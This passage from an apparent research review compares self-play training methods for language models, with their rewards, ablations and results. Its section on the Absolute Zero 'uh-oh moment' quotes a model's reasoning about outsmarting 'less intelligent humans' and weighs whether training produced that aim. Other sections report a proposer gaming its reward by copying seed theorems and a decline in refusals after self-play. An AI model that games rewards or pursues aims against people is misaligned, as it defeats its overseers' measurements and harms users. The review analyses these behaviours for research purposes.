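The main test compares each trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Language Self-Play won 40.6% of comparisons, ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions won 40.9%, and self-play without the quality score won 40.1%. Ties count separately, so a model identical to the original would win about a third of the time. Self-play came close to training on existing instructions. The half-point difference made by the quality score is too small to mean much. If the score helps, it does so by keeping longer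 runs stable, and Kuba and colleagues say that with it they could continue training "effectively, indefinitely".

### G-Zero prefers the answer with a hint

Reward models misjudge some answers, and a solver can learn to exploit these errors. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge. It trains two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver. The proposer writes a request and a hint, and the solver answers once without the hint and once with it. G-Zero then trains the solver to favour the hinted answer when it sees only the request. It does this with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one.

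The proposer earns reward for hints that change the solver's mind. For an unhinted answer of T tokens, the measure is

δ = (1/T) Σₜ [log π(aₜ | request) − log π(aₜ | request, hint)]

where aₜ is each token of the answer, given the tokens before it. A δ of 0.05, roughly the average in the training data, means that the hint made each token of the original answer about 5% less likely. The proposer loses reward for long hints and repeated requests.

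This measures change, which isn't always improvement. Suppose the solver first answers the question about 100! correctly, with 24. The hint "count the multiples of 5 up to 100" could lead it to change its answer to 20. The proposer would then get a reward for making the answer worse, and DPO would train the solver to prefer 20.

G-Zero has no direct protection against this. It discards the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because those hints may give the answer away, and removes hinted answers that are repetitive or much longer than the originals. A false hint with a small effect would pass. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method comes close to the best possible solver, but their bound gets worse as more pairs are in the wrong order. The proof therefore assumes that hints usually help.

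After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven measures are different ways of scoring one instruction-following test, IFEval. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the Qwen model went from 7.2% to 12.4%, although less than a tenth of its training pairs were about maths. Its score on AlpacaEval fell slightly. In the first round, filtering by δ raised the Qwen model's average by only 0.3 points over keeping every pair. These gains are small and don't show whether the hinted answers were usually better.

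### J-Zero trains the judge as well

J-Zero, from August 2026, goes back to using a judge. Chu and colleagues argue that a fixed judge limits progress, because the solver eventually produces answers the judge can't tell apart. They therefore train the judge in every round, alongside the proposer and solver.

If the judge learned from its own scores, it would reinforce its own mistakes. J-Zero instead gives it pairs of answers whose order depends on how they were produced:

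- The solver's answer ranks above the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer built from parts ranks above the solver's direct answer. The proposer splits the task into smaller questions, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results.

For each pair, the judge's loss is −log σ(J⁺ − J⁻), where J⁺ and J⁻ are its scores for the higher- and lower-ranked answers and σ turns the difference into a probability. The loss falls as the judge scores the higher-ranked answer further above the other.

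Chu and colleagues tested these assumed rankings by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. It chose the solver's answer over the proposer's 87.9% of the time in the first round and about 66% of the time later. It chose the combined answer 21.1% of the time at first. That figure stayed below half until the fourth round, then rose to between 70% and 80%.

Chu and colleagues conclude that the judge always has a usable signal, because one kind of pair is reliable early in training and the other later. But the judge trains on both kinds throughout, so if they were equally common, only about 55% of the first round's rankings would have matched Claude's. Training may still have worked because the judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model that was already competent. The "zero data" in the paper's title doesn't count what that model had already learned.

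The next table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. The first column covers maths, general reasoning and instruction following, and the second covers open-ended chat and creative writing.

| Setup | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

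With its judge frozen, J-Zero still achieved about four-fifths of its full improvement on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones. But it levelled off after about three rounds, while the version that trained the judge kept improving through all ten.

J-Zero also has an advantage over R-Zero and G-Zero on the open-ended tests, because it trains the solver with a model built to predict preferences, and preferred answers score higher on these tests. The comparison shows that a good reward model helps, but it tests the three self-play designs less directly.

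The baseline results are uncertain. When Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with R-Zero, the model's average on IFEval rose from 54.7 to 59.1. In the G-Zero paper, R-Zero lowered the same model's average on the same test from 52.8 to 48.0. Different judges can't explain the disagreement, because a program scores IFEval. The two groups may have used different settings or stopped at different rounds. Until someone reconciles their results, a lead of a few points over R-Zero in either paper is weak evidence of a better method.

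## How the two roles change during training

During self-play, a falling solve rate could mean that the questions are getting harder or that the solver is getting worse. The rate could also stay steady while both roles change. To tell these cases apart, researchers save questions and models from different points in training and test the saved models on the saved questions.

### The questions get harder

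Chae and colleagues reran the Absolute Zero code and collected 800 deduction questions from points in training 25 steps apart. The 7B coder model from before self-play and its trained version then each answered every question eight times. Neither model changed during the test, so any trend had to come from the questions. Solve rates were lower on questions from later in training, which means the proposer had learned to write harder ones. The trained model also wrote longer answers to the harder questions, while the original model adjusted the length of its answers much less.

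Zhao and colleagues found that two standard measures of the complexity of the proposer's programs rose during training, although neither was part of the reward. Some of the added complexity may be unnecessary. When the solver had to rebuild a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, the solver's version scored 0.27 lower on average than the proposer's original on one of these measures. A single if-statement adds one point on that measure, so the difference equals about one extra branch in every four programs.

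Zhao and colleagues tried to force the difficulty up by making the proposer build new programs out of its earlier ones. This worked less well, because the model often wrote a function that called an old program and returned the result unchanged, which made the task no harder.

*Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) describes a system for training search agents in which the questions also became harder. This was part of the reason its solver earned less reward late in training, so a falling reward does not necessarily mean a weaker solver. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that average difficulty in PasoDoble stayed between about 1.8 and 2.2 on their scale for 200 steps when the proposer worked from extracts of mathematical text. The extracts may limit how hard its questions can be.

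Chae and colleagues also changed the difficulty that the proposer aims for by replacing 1 − s with R-Zero's formula, which moves the success rate that earns the most reward from about 26% to 50%. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, and they conclude that R-Zero's gains must come from other parts of its design. That conclusion is too strong for one small difference, and the same two rewards ranked in the opposite order in the SPICE experiments. Together, the two results give no clear reason to prefer either target.

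### Both roles become more predictable

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a model is about what to write next. Chae and colleagues calculate it from the model's own responses:

H = −(1/|D|) Σₓ (1/|yₓ|) Σₜ log π(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x)

Here D is a set of prompts, yₓ is the response to prompt x, and yₜ is one token of that response. The formula averages −log π, which is large for tokens to which the model gave a low probability. If every token had a probability of 50%, the entropy would be 0.69, and at 90% it would be 0.11.

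Entropy fell during self-play at both model sizes, as it usually does in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's throughout. Chae and colleagues take this as a reason to encourage more variety in the proposer, but the gap could simply reflect the difference between the two roles, since there are many good ways to write a new program but only one correct output for a given program and input.

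They also trained the 3B model without updates from the proposer's responses, and its entropy stayed higher. They attribute this to training both roles, which they say doubles the pressure on the weights. The "frozen" proposer still changed, because it shares its weights with the solver. Higher entropy isn't an advantage in itself, since a model that trains less usually keeps more of its original uncertainty.

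Low entropy in the solver can leave the proposer with no reward to learn from. In one theorem-proving run, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. The solver soon gave nearly the same response every time, so most problems had a solve rate of 0 or 1 and earned the proposer no reward. Under the Absolute Zero rule with eight attempts per task, the proposer earns an average of 0.01 for a task the solver gets right 99% of the time and 0.07 for one it gets right 1% of the time, compared with 0.65 at the best difficulty. Training the solver with a variant of REINFORCE instead kept its entropy stable, and the proposer continued to earn reward.

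High entropy doesn't guarantee varied tasks, since R-Zero's proposer can reword old questions. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that in R-Zero runs on the 4B and 8B Qwen3 base models, the real variety of the questions stopped growing early, about when the solver's progress levels off. Standard measures of word variety didn't show this. The proposed remedy blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch so that it can't keep reusing the same phrases.

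### More reliable answers, but few new ones

Falling entropy helps explain the pass@k results described earlier, in which the trained models did better than the original models with a few attempts per problem but no better with many. Suppose the original model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%, and that training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 0.2%.

| | Average success, 1 attempt | Average success, 256 attempts |
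|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 40% | 70% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it almost never finds a solution that the original could find. The measured loss was far smaller. Chae and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of questions tends to cause a larger loss at large k, and they suggest that the changing questions in self-play help the model keep its range of solutions.

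The pass@k curves show no sign that self-play let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, but they are averages, so a model that gained a few problems and lost a few others would look unchanged. A stricter test would be to list the problems the original model failed on every attempt and check whether the trained model ever solves one. The test would also need to rule out lucky guesses on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

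Chae and colleagues also found that self-play left about 45.7% of the 7B coder model's weights unchanged. The share was higher in models trained from the same start by ordinary reinforcement learning, and lower in models trained to imitate examples. They attribute the larger change under self-play than under ordinary reinforcement learning to the model's two roles. Training length is another possible cause, since Zhao and colleagues say they trained for more steps than is typical.

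### The moving-target problem

The Absolute Zero Reasoner updates both roles together, but R-Zero trains its proposer against a fixed solver and then trains the solver. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, argue that this makes training unstable, because the proposer adapts to a solver that is about to change. They support the argument with a deliberately simple model:

- Each question has a difficulty τ, and the solver has an ability φ. Both are single numbers.
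- The solver answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(τ − φ)), which is ½ when τ = φ.
- The proposer's reward is −|p − ½|, so it does best when the solver is right half the time.
- The proposer takes one small step that improves its expected reward against the current solver. The solver's ability then changes by η.

Their theorem applies when nearly all of the proposer's questions have a difficulty close to φ + δ, where δ lies between 0 and η. If the proposer then takes a small enough step that raises its reward against the current solver, that step must lower its reward against the next solver.

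To see why, let φ = 0 and η = 1, and suppose the proposer writes questions of difficulty 0.4. These are slightly too hard for the current solver, so the proposer moves to 0.3. But the solver's ability then rises to 1, which makes both kinds of question too easy. The table uses R-Zero's reward, 1 − 2|p − ½|, which ranks questions in the same order.

| Question difficulty | Success, current solver | Reward | Success, improved solver | Reward |
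|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (before the step) | 40% | 0.80 | 65% | 0.71 |
| 0.3 (after the step) | 43% | 0.85 | 67% | 0.66 |

The step gains the proposer 0.05 against the current solver and loses it about the same amount against the improved one.

If the solver is improving, the reversal can happen only when questions are too hard for it now but will be too easy after its next update. When questions are already too easy, making them harder is right both before and after the update. If the solver improves by the same amount each time and the proposer's steps stay small, the reversal can happen only once. After that, the questions are always a little too easy and the proposer keeps making them harder. In this model, the proposer therefore lags behind the solver unless the solver sometimes gets worse or the proposer takes large or erratic steps.

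The theorem also applies only to the proposer's reward. In the model, the solver improves by η whatever questions it receives, so the theorem can't show that a badly timed step harms the solver. In the example, the step changes the improved solver's success rate from 65% to 67%, which would hardly matter for training.

### Difficulty swings in a rerun of R-Zero

Fan and colleagues then reran R-Zero and tested the solver from every round on the questions from every round, using DeepSeek-V3.2's answers as the correct ones. The questions did not always get harder from one round to the next, and new solvers did not always do better than earlier ones on the same questions, as they would have if training had gone smoothly. The fourth proposer's questions were easier than the third's for all the solvers, and the fifth's were harder again.

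When questions become easier for every solver at once, the questions must have changed, so the rerun is good evidence that the difficulty of R-Zero's questions can swing between rounds. Chae and colleagues ran nearly the same test on Absolute Zero and found that difficulty rose. This difference may be because Absolute Zero never holds either role fixed for a block of updates, so the proposer's target moves less between proposer updates. But the two systems also differ in their tasks and in how they check answers.

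Fan and colleagues also report that accuracy on matched pairs of proposer and solver averaged 44.3% and showed no trend towards the 50% target. This is weaker evidence, because R-Zero rewards the proposer for questions on which 50% of the solver's answers *agree* with the majority answer, which can be wrong. Suppose the proposer hits that target exactly on every question and 70% of the majority answers are right. Half the answers to those 70% of questions are correct, which contributes 35 points of accuracy. On the other 30%, at most half the answers can be correct, which adds between 0 and 15 points. True accuracy would then be between 35% and 50%, even though the proposer had met its target.

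The rerun's results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it, because it didn't measure whether a proposer update that helped against one solver hurt against the next. Random variation between rounds, or a shift to different subjects, could also produce one easy set of questions. The solvers' uneven progress does fit the model, because a solver whose ability sometimes falls is one of the few things that would make the model's proposer reverse repeatedly.

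A real test of whether the theorem explains the swings would require saving the proposer just before and after its training in each round, then measuring both versions' rewards against the old and new solvers. Varying the number of solver updates per round would also help, because longer blocks of solver training should make reversals more common if the theorem is the explanation.

### Training the proposer first

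DARC, the system that Fan and colleagues built in response, uses two copies of a model and trains them one after the other. The proposer receives a document and one of three difficulty levels, which correspond to success rates of 80%, 50% and 20%. Its reward for a question is

1 − |s − target|

where s is the solve rate of the untrained base model, which stays fixed. If the base model gets three of eight attempts right, the question earns 0.875 when the target is 50% and 0.575 when it is 80%. A question that isn't based on the document earns −1, according to a separate language model that acts as judge.

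The proposer then stops training and writes up to 60,000 questions, which the solver works through from easy to hard. For each question, the solver answers eight times with the document in view, and the most common answer becomes the label. The solver has to reach that answer without the document. The questions stay fixed during this stage, though the labels can still change as the solver trains.

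The next table gives average accuracy on nine maths and general-reasoning benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 52.8 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base | 24.6 | 35.2 | 35.5 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

SPICE is the most useful comparison because it also takes its questions from documents but keeps rewarding the proposer for the current solver's results. Fan and colleagues ran SPICE themselves with the same documents and prompts, and DARC beat it by 2.0 to 2.4 points on all three models. The two systems also produce their labels differently, so the gap isn't purely the effect of DARC's fixed target. When Fan and colleagues replaced DARC's labels with ordinary majority votes, its maths average on the 4B model fell by 1.7 points and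 its general average by 0.5. They published no ablation that rewards DARC's proposer for the changing solver's results, which would test the effect of the fixed target directly.

The results of reusing questions are a better argument for their approach. When the 8B model trained on questions from the 4B model's proposer, it averaged 70.9 in maths and 37.5 in general reasoning, compared with 71.1 and 37.8 when it trained on questions from its own proposer. Questions written for a smaller model worked almost as well, so matching questions closely to the solver can't be very important, at least over a run of fewer than 120 updates (60,000 questions at 512 per update).

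In a longer run, the fixed difficulty levels would become a limitation, because a question that the base model solves 20% of the time would eventually be easy for the solver. The proposer would then need retraining against a stronger solver, so its target would change again, although in larger and less frequent steps.

### The "uh-oh moment"

The most widely quoted text from Absolute Zero appeared at step 132 of the Llama-3.1-8B run. The model generated reasoning about a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function that would be hard for machine learning models to figure out, with the stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and present it as a safety concern.

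Their figure shows the model and the step number but not the role, the prompt or the program that followed. The role is fairly clear from the text, which is about designing a function whose output is hard to deduce from its input. That is the proposer's job in a deduction task. The induction solver also writes functions, but only to match given examples. Zhao and colleagues print the deduction proposer's prompt elsewhere in the paper, and much of the alarming text closely parallels it.

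| What the model wrote | Nearest wording in the prompt |
|---|---|
| A function whose output is "extremely difficult to deduce" | A program that "demands deep algorithmic reasoning to deduce the output" |
| "ludicrous and convoluted" | The criteria include difficulty and creativity |
| "less intelligent humans" | A "test subject" will take "an I.Q. test" |
| Machine learning models "such as Snippi" | No mention of other models, though "snippet" appears many times |
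| "outsmart" | No direct equivalent |

The prompt also tells the model to begin by planning how its program will be challenging, so the model may have been restating its instructions in an exaggerated style. A small model asked to write a difficult I.Q. test could plausibly produce a boast about outsmarting people without any self-play training.

The other reading is that the reward gave the model the goal of making the solver fail. The proposer earns more when the solver fails more often, up to a point, and Zhao and colleagues describe the two roles' rewards as "mildly adversarial". Training could also have reinforced the boast itself. If the program was suitably hard, training assigned the words before it the same advantage as the program, whether or not they had helped the model write it.

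But the text doesn't match the reward well, because the reward favours moderately hard programs over "extremely difficult" ones. No person takes part in the training, so the model was never rewarded for defeating humans. The rising difficulty of a proposer's questions is better evidence that it learns to make the solver fail, and it can learn this without hostile language or an aim that carries over to other situations. It seems more likely that the text echoes the prompt, although this doesn't explain the references to other models.

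It is also unclear how common such text was. Zhao and colleagues say it appeared "occasionally" and that they saw "several instances", but they print only one example and give no count. At the published batch size, the model would have written about 25,000 proposals by step 132.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have re-examined the Llama run. The nearest follow-up is *Your Agent May Misevolve* by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that wrote *Spurious Rewards*. They used benchmarks of harmful requests to test Absolute Zero models trained from Qwen2.5, and all of the models gave safe responses less often than before self-play. They also repeated the training on two 7B models for 200 steps, measured safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually.

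This is a more substantial safety finding than one strange paragraph, but it concerns a different problem, because a model can become more willing to answer harmful requests without developing any goal of its own. A before-and-after comparison also can't show whether competition between the roles caused the change, since other kinds of further training can weaken a model's refusals too.

Zhao and colleagues said they were releasing their code, models and logs, so others could check the Llama text more directly. Other researchers could give the original and trained Llama models the same prompt a few thousand times each and count the boasts. Similar counts would suggest that the prompt caused the boasts. If the trained model produced far more boasts, the next step would be to remove the prompt's wording about difficulty and I.Q. tests and see whether the boasts continued.

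## Whether rewarding the proposer improves the solver

In most published tests, the solver does only slightly worse when the proposer isn't rewarded. The proposer's questions do get harder during training, which shows that the reward affects what it writes, but this is less direct evidence because it doesn't show that the solver learns more as a result.

### Training without the proposer's reward

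Zhao and colleagues ran this test on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which still wrote its own tasks but was trained only on its answers as solver. *CompassPlay* repeats the comparison on the coder version, and Wei and colleagues tested several reduced versions of Self-play SWE-RL.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) offers related evidence from a system whose proposer is never trained. The system trains a 3B coder model to write Rust programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. Each task is a formal specification, such as a rule that a function must return its input in sorted order, and a tool called Verus checks that the program obeys it for every allowed input. The proposer's prompt contains twelve earlier tasks, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the current solver's solve rate, and an instruction to write a new task at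 one of these levels. The labels carry much the same information as a difficulty reward, but they change only the prompt.

The table lists the *ablations*, which are experiments that remove one part of a system. The scores for Propose, Solve, Verify are averages of nine measures on three sets of Rust problems.

| System | What changed | Score after the change | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, original | No reward for the proposer | Coding 54.8, maths 36.0 | Coding 55.2, maths 38.4 |
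| Absolute Zero, rerun in *CompassPlay* | No reward for the proposer | Coding 55.0, maths 48.0 | Coding 56.9, maths 47.7 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Same reward for every valid bug, whatever its solve rate | Almost the same | Results on a graph only |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Repair practice only, on bugs from earlier runs | Lower | Results on a graph only |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Practice at planting bugs only | Performance got worse | Results on a graph only |
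| Propose, Solve, Verify | No difficulty labels | 40.9 | 43.3 |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | The same example tasks in every prompt | 38.7 | 43.3 |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | No new tasks | 30.3 | 43.3 |
| PasoDoble, two copies | Proposer frozen | 1.1 to 4.4 points lower | Six models |
| OPT-Zero | No reward for the proposer | 75.1 | 81.6 |

In the original Absolute Zero experiment, the combined average rose from 39.8 to 45.4 without the proposer's reward and to 46.8 with it, so four-fifths of the gain came without the reward. In the rerun, the fraction was nearly the same for coding, where the model started at 46.6. In maths, the solver-only model finished slightly ahead.

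The rerun included only one solver-only run, against three of the full method, so the 0.3-point lead in maths means little. But the solver-only model was level or ahead on four of the five maths benchmarks. It fell behind only on AMC 2023, where the gap amounts to two or three of the 40 questions. This rerun shows no sign that the difficulty reward helped with maths.

Zhao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own result, writing that training the proposer "may not be the most critical factor for now". They suspect that interference between the two roles hides some of the benefit.

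Comparing the two versions after equal numbers of updates may also overstate the reward's benefit. In the *CompassPlay* rerun, the solver-only version used 70 GPU-hours (hours of running time multiplied by the number of processors), nearly as many as the full method's 71, because it still measured every task's solve rate, even though it didn't use the results. Measuring solve rates and computing the reward takes 44% of each step in the full method, so a solver-only run that skipped this could complete up to 1.8 times as many steps in the same number of GPU-hours.

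### Fresh tasks, practice at writing, or the right difficulty

A solver could gain from self-play because it keeps getting new tasks, because learning to write tasks improves the weights it shares with the proposer, or because the difficulty reward makes the tasks suit it better. Most of the ablations remove more than one of these factors at once.

| Version | New tasks for the solver | Practice at writing tasks | Difficulty reward |
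|---|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-RL or Absolute Zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-RL, same reward for every valid bug | Yes | Yes | No |
| Absolute Zero, solver only | Yes | No | No |
| SWE-RL, repair only | No | No | No |
| SWE-RL, planting bugs only | No | Yes | Yes |

The cleanest test of the difficulty reward is the SWE-RL version that rewards every valid bug equally, because it keeps the other two components. Wei and colleagues call the advantage of including the solve rate "largely negligible".

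The difficulty labels in Propose, Solve, Verify had a somewhat clearer effect. Without them, performance dropped by 2.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant on six of the nine measures. But the labels controlled difficulty poorly. The average solve rate was 55% for tasks the proposer meant to be easy, 45% for medium tasks and 36% for hard ones. The standard deviation among the "easy" tasks was 0.47, close to the 0.50 it would be if the solver always succeeded on 55% of them and always failed on the rest. Many of these tasks must therefore have been either trivial or impossible for the solver. Better control might bring a larger benefit, but nobody has shown this yet.

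The evidence is strongest for the benefit of new tasks. The published scores imply that the Rust solver would average 30.3 if trained only on the original problems. Adding new tasks without difficulty labels raises the average to 40.9, about four-fifths of the way to the full method's score. When Wilf and colleagues kept the same examples in every prompt, the share of unique proposals fell from 45.3% to 29.3%, and the solver had fewer than half as many solvable new tasks to train on. This loss could explain most of the fall in the solver's average to 38.7.

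Spreading the tasks over several rounds helped too. The solver's first attempt succeeded on 21.0% of one problem set after a single round of 1,000 new tasks, 28.0% after a single round of 4,000, and 42.3% after 1,000 tasks spread over five rounds. Part of this gain probably comes from the solver rather than the proposer, because in each round an improved solver retries all the earlier tasks and can find solutions it missed before.

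New tasks help only if something checks the answers. When Wilf and colleagues trained the solver on all its solutions, including those Verus had rejected, its average score fell to 27.9, below the score for training on the original problems alone.

The evidence is mixed on whether practice at writing tasks makes a model better at solving them. It helped OPT-Zero's model, probably because the proposer there does much of the solver's job, but practice at planting bugs made the SWE-RL model worse at repairing software. Planting a bug requires an agent to navigate a project, but not to work out a repair.

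A cleaner experiment would use separate copies of a model as proposer and solver, and reward the proposer for valid tasks in one run and for valid tasks of the right difficulty in another. Any gap in the solver's performance between the runs would have to come from the tasks. PasoDoble's experiment with a frozen proposer is close to this, but freezing the proposer also stopped it from learning to write valid questions and correct answers.

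### SOAR measures what the solver learns

The weak effect of difficulty rewards may only mean that the solve rate is a poor guide to how much the solver learns from a task. In their general description of Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues define the proposer's reward as the model's expected improvement from training on a task. The formula they use, 1 − s, is a substitute that takes less compute. A learning reward is meant to measure the improvement directly.

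Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measure it directly with a system called SOAR. They collected competition maths problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts, which leaves ordinary reinforcement learning with almost no right answers to reinforce. SOAR uses two copies of the model, and one round works like this:

1. The proposer writes several groups of 64 questions, each with its own answer. It never sees the hard problems.
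2. For each group, a temporary copy of the solver trains on the questions for ten steps.
3. The temporary copy answers 64 of the hard problems, and so does the solver it came from. Every question in the group earns the difference in accuracy.
4. The training code discards the temporary copies, and the proposer learns from the rewards.

If the solver gets one of the 64 hard problems right and the temporary copy gets three, each question in the group gets a reward of 2/64, or about 0.03. This measure is noisy because a single lucky answer could account for half of it. Sundaram and colleagues therefore train several temporary copies on each group and average the results. The shared reward also doesn't distinguish a useful question from 63 useless ones in the same group.

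When the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, the best temporary copy replaces the solver, and later rewards measure improvement over the new solver. This replacement happened at most four times in a run of up to 200 rounds, so the final solvers had trained on no more than 256 invented questions.

Sundaram and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on those few questions together with the hard problems, then tested it on hard problems it had not seen. On problems from the MATH dataset, it found a right answer within 32 attempts about 19% of the time, compared with 9.6% for a model trained on the hard problems alone. Giving that second model four times as many attempts per problem during training added only 2.8 percentage points.

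The SOAR experiments also included three proposers trained with a difficulty reward in place of the learning reward. Questions from one of these brought little or no progress on any of the three benchmarks, while questions from different SOAR proposers all gave similar results. The difficulty reward also narrowed the range of questions. By one estimate, a set of 128 questions contained about 35 distinct ideas when it came from an untrained proposer, 32 to 35 when it came from SOAR's proposers and 11 when it came from the proposers with a difficulty reward. This is good evidence that a learning reward can preserve variety, though three proposers are too few to say how often a difficulty reward fails this badly.

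Some solvers that practised on the untrained proposer's questions did about as well as those that practised on SOAR's, but results with the untrained proposer were less consistent. SOAR's reward therefore seems to make good questions more common without giving the proposer a new ability. As in other cases, learning to write questions didn't by itself make the proposer better at solving the hard problems.

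Many of the useful questions came with wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that 63% of the questions that led to the solver's promotions made mathematical sense and that only 32.8% had a fully correct solution. Proposers with a difficulty reward supplied correct solutions 55% of the time, but the solver learned less from their questions. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure of a question matters more than a correct answer when a model is stuck. They acknowledge that the narrower range of questions from the difficulty reward could also explain this result. Under either explanation, a learning reward can favour a wrong answer if training on it helps the solver.

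### Estimating the improvement from two gradients

*CompassPlay* replaces SOAR's trial training by calculating how one small training step on each proposed task would change the solver's loss on known solutions to a set of reference problems. The loss is low when the solver gives those solutions a high probability.

Let θ be the solver's weights, L(θ) its average loss on the reference solutions, and g the gradient of its loss on a verified solution to the proposed task. A training step of size η moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg. The benefit of the step is the fall in the reference loss:

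U = L(θ) − L(θ − ηg)

For a small enough step, the loss changes by roughly its slope multiplied by the distance moved. If h is the gradient of L at θ, then

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η(g · h)

and so U ≈ η(g · h). The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the step size. Computing g · h takes two gradients and doesn't change the model.

The product g · h grows with the length of g, so a task can score highly just because its gradient is large. *CompassPlay* therefore divides by both lengths and uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

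reward = (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

The reward is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model has only two weights, currently 3 and 4, and its reference loss is ½(θ₁² + θ₂²). The loss is 12.5, and its gradient is (3, 4). The proposer writes four tasks, and the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts at each one, so a reward of 1 − s gives each task 0.75. The next table shows what a step of size 0.1 on each task would do.

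| Task | Gradient of the task's loss | Estimated fall in reference loss | Actual fall | Cosine reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 2.4 | 2.275 | 0.96 |
| B | (12, 5) | 5.6 | 4.755 | 0.86 |
| C | (4, −3) | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |
| D | (−4, −3) | −2.4 | −2.525 | −0.96 |

Practice on A or B helps with the reference problems, C makes almost no difference, and D hurts. The plain product ranks B above A because B's gradient is longer. That ranking is right at this step size, but with a step of 0.5, B overshoots and lowers the loss by 6.875, compared with 8.875 for A. The cosine ranks A first at any step size.

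In single training runs, the cosine finished ahead of the plain product by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in maths, although the plain product led in maths until about step 160. Both runs used gradients of the reinforcement learning objective, which is closer to how the solver trains than the loss on a written solution is. The simpler version, based on written solutions, did better for the same computation because its 200 steps took 93 GPU-hours instead of 161.

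### Small gains at a moderate cost

In the coding experiment, the reference set is 32 problems from the MATH training data. The solver still trains only on Python tasks, and the proposer is never shown the maths problems.

| Proposer reward | Runs | Coding | Maths | GPU-hours for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Difficulty | 3 | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| Gradient alignment | 3 | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

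Gradient alignment beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in maths, with a higher average on all eight benchmarks. The coding gain is smaller but more reliable, at about three and a half times its standard error compared with one and a half times for maths. Gradient alignment also beat the solver-only run by 2.3 points in maths, but most of that lead comes from the 40 questions of AMC 2023. On the other four maths benchmarks, the lead averages 0.6 points.

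The extra computation needed for the alignment reward also reduces its advantage. The difficulty reward was ahead in both coding and maths after 40 GPU-hours, but after 69 GPU-hours the alignment reward led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in maths.

*CompassPlay* doesn't report two controls that would make the result easier to interpret. The first would align the tasks with an unrelated set of problems, to test whether the content of the reference matters. This is unclear because coding improved even though the reference contained only maths. The second would train the solver directly on the 32 problems, since the difficulty reward has no access to their solutions.

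It includes a version of SOAR, rebuilt from the published description because no code was available. Each proposer update needed 16 short training runs, and 20 updates used 109 GPU-hours, more than a full 200-step run with gradient alignment. The 256 proposals in each update received between two and four distinct reward values.

The rebuilt SOAR finished at 42.2 in coding and 33.2 in maths, below the untrained model's 46.6 and 40.5. This is weak evidence against the original, which used separate copies of the model, ran for up to 200 updates and wrote maths questions to help with a reference set of maths problems. The rebuilt version had to write Python tasks to help with maths problems the model couldn't solve, and it differed from the original method in five documented ways. The difference in compute is more convincing, since 16 training runs per update will take a lot of compute in any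 system.

### When the proposer copies the reference

The theorem-proving experiment in *CompassPlay* shows how a learning reward can go wrong. It uses two copies of a 7B model and the same 3,323 Lean theorems as the Stanford experiments with a Guide. The proposer sees a theorem that the solver has already proved, called the *seed*, and writes a new one. The reference gradient comes from the solver's own proof of the seed, not from an outside reference set.

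The easiest way to match that gradient is to copy the seed. A copy has much the same proof, so its cosine will be close to 1. It is also eligible for reward if the solver proves it in only some attempts and it isn't among the easiest theorems in the batch. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies of their seeds, compared with less than 1% under a difficulty reward. In a closer check at iteration 39, 77.5% were identical to the seed except for theorem and variable names.

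The remedy is to multiply the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the share of distinct symbols and words that the new theorem and its seed have in common. A near-copy with a cosine of 1 and a J of 0.9 then gets a reward of 0.1, while a theorem less similar to its seed, with a cosine of 0.4 and a J of 0.3, gets 0.28. With this novelty factor, the rate of copying stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150.

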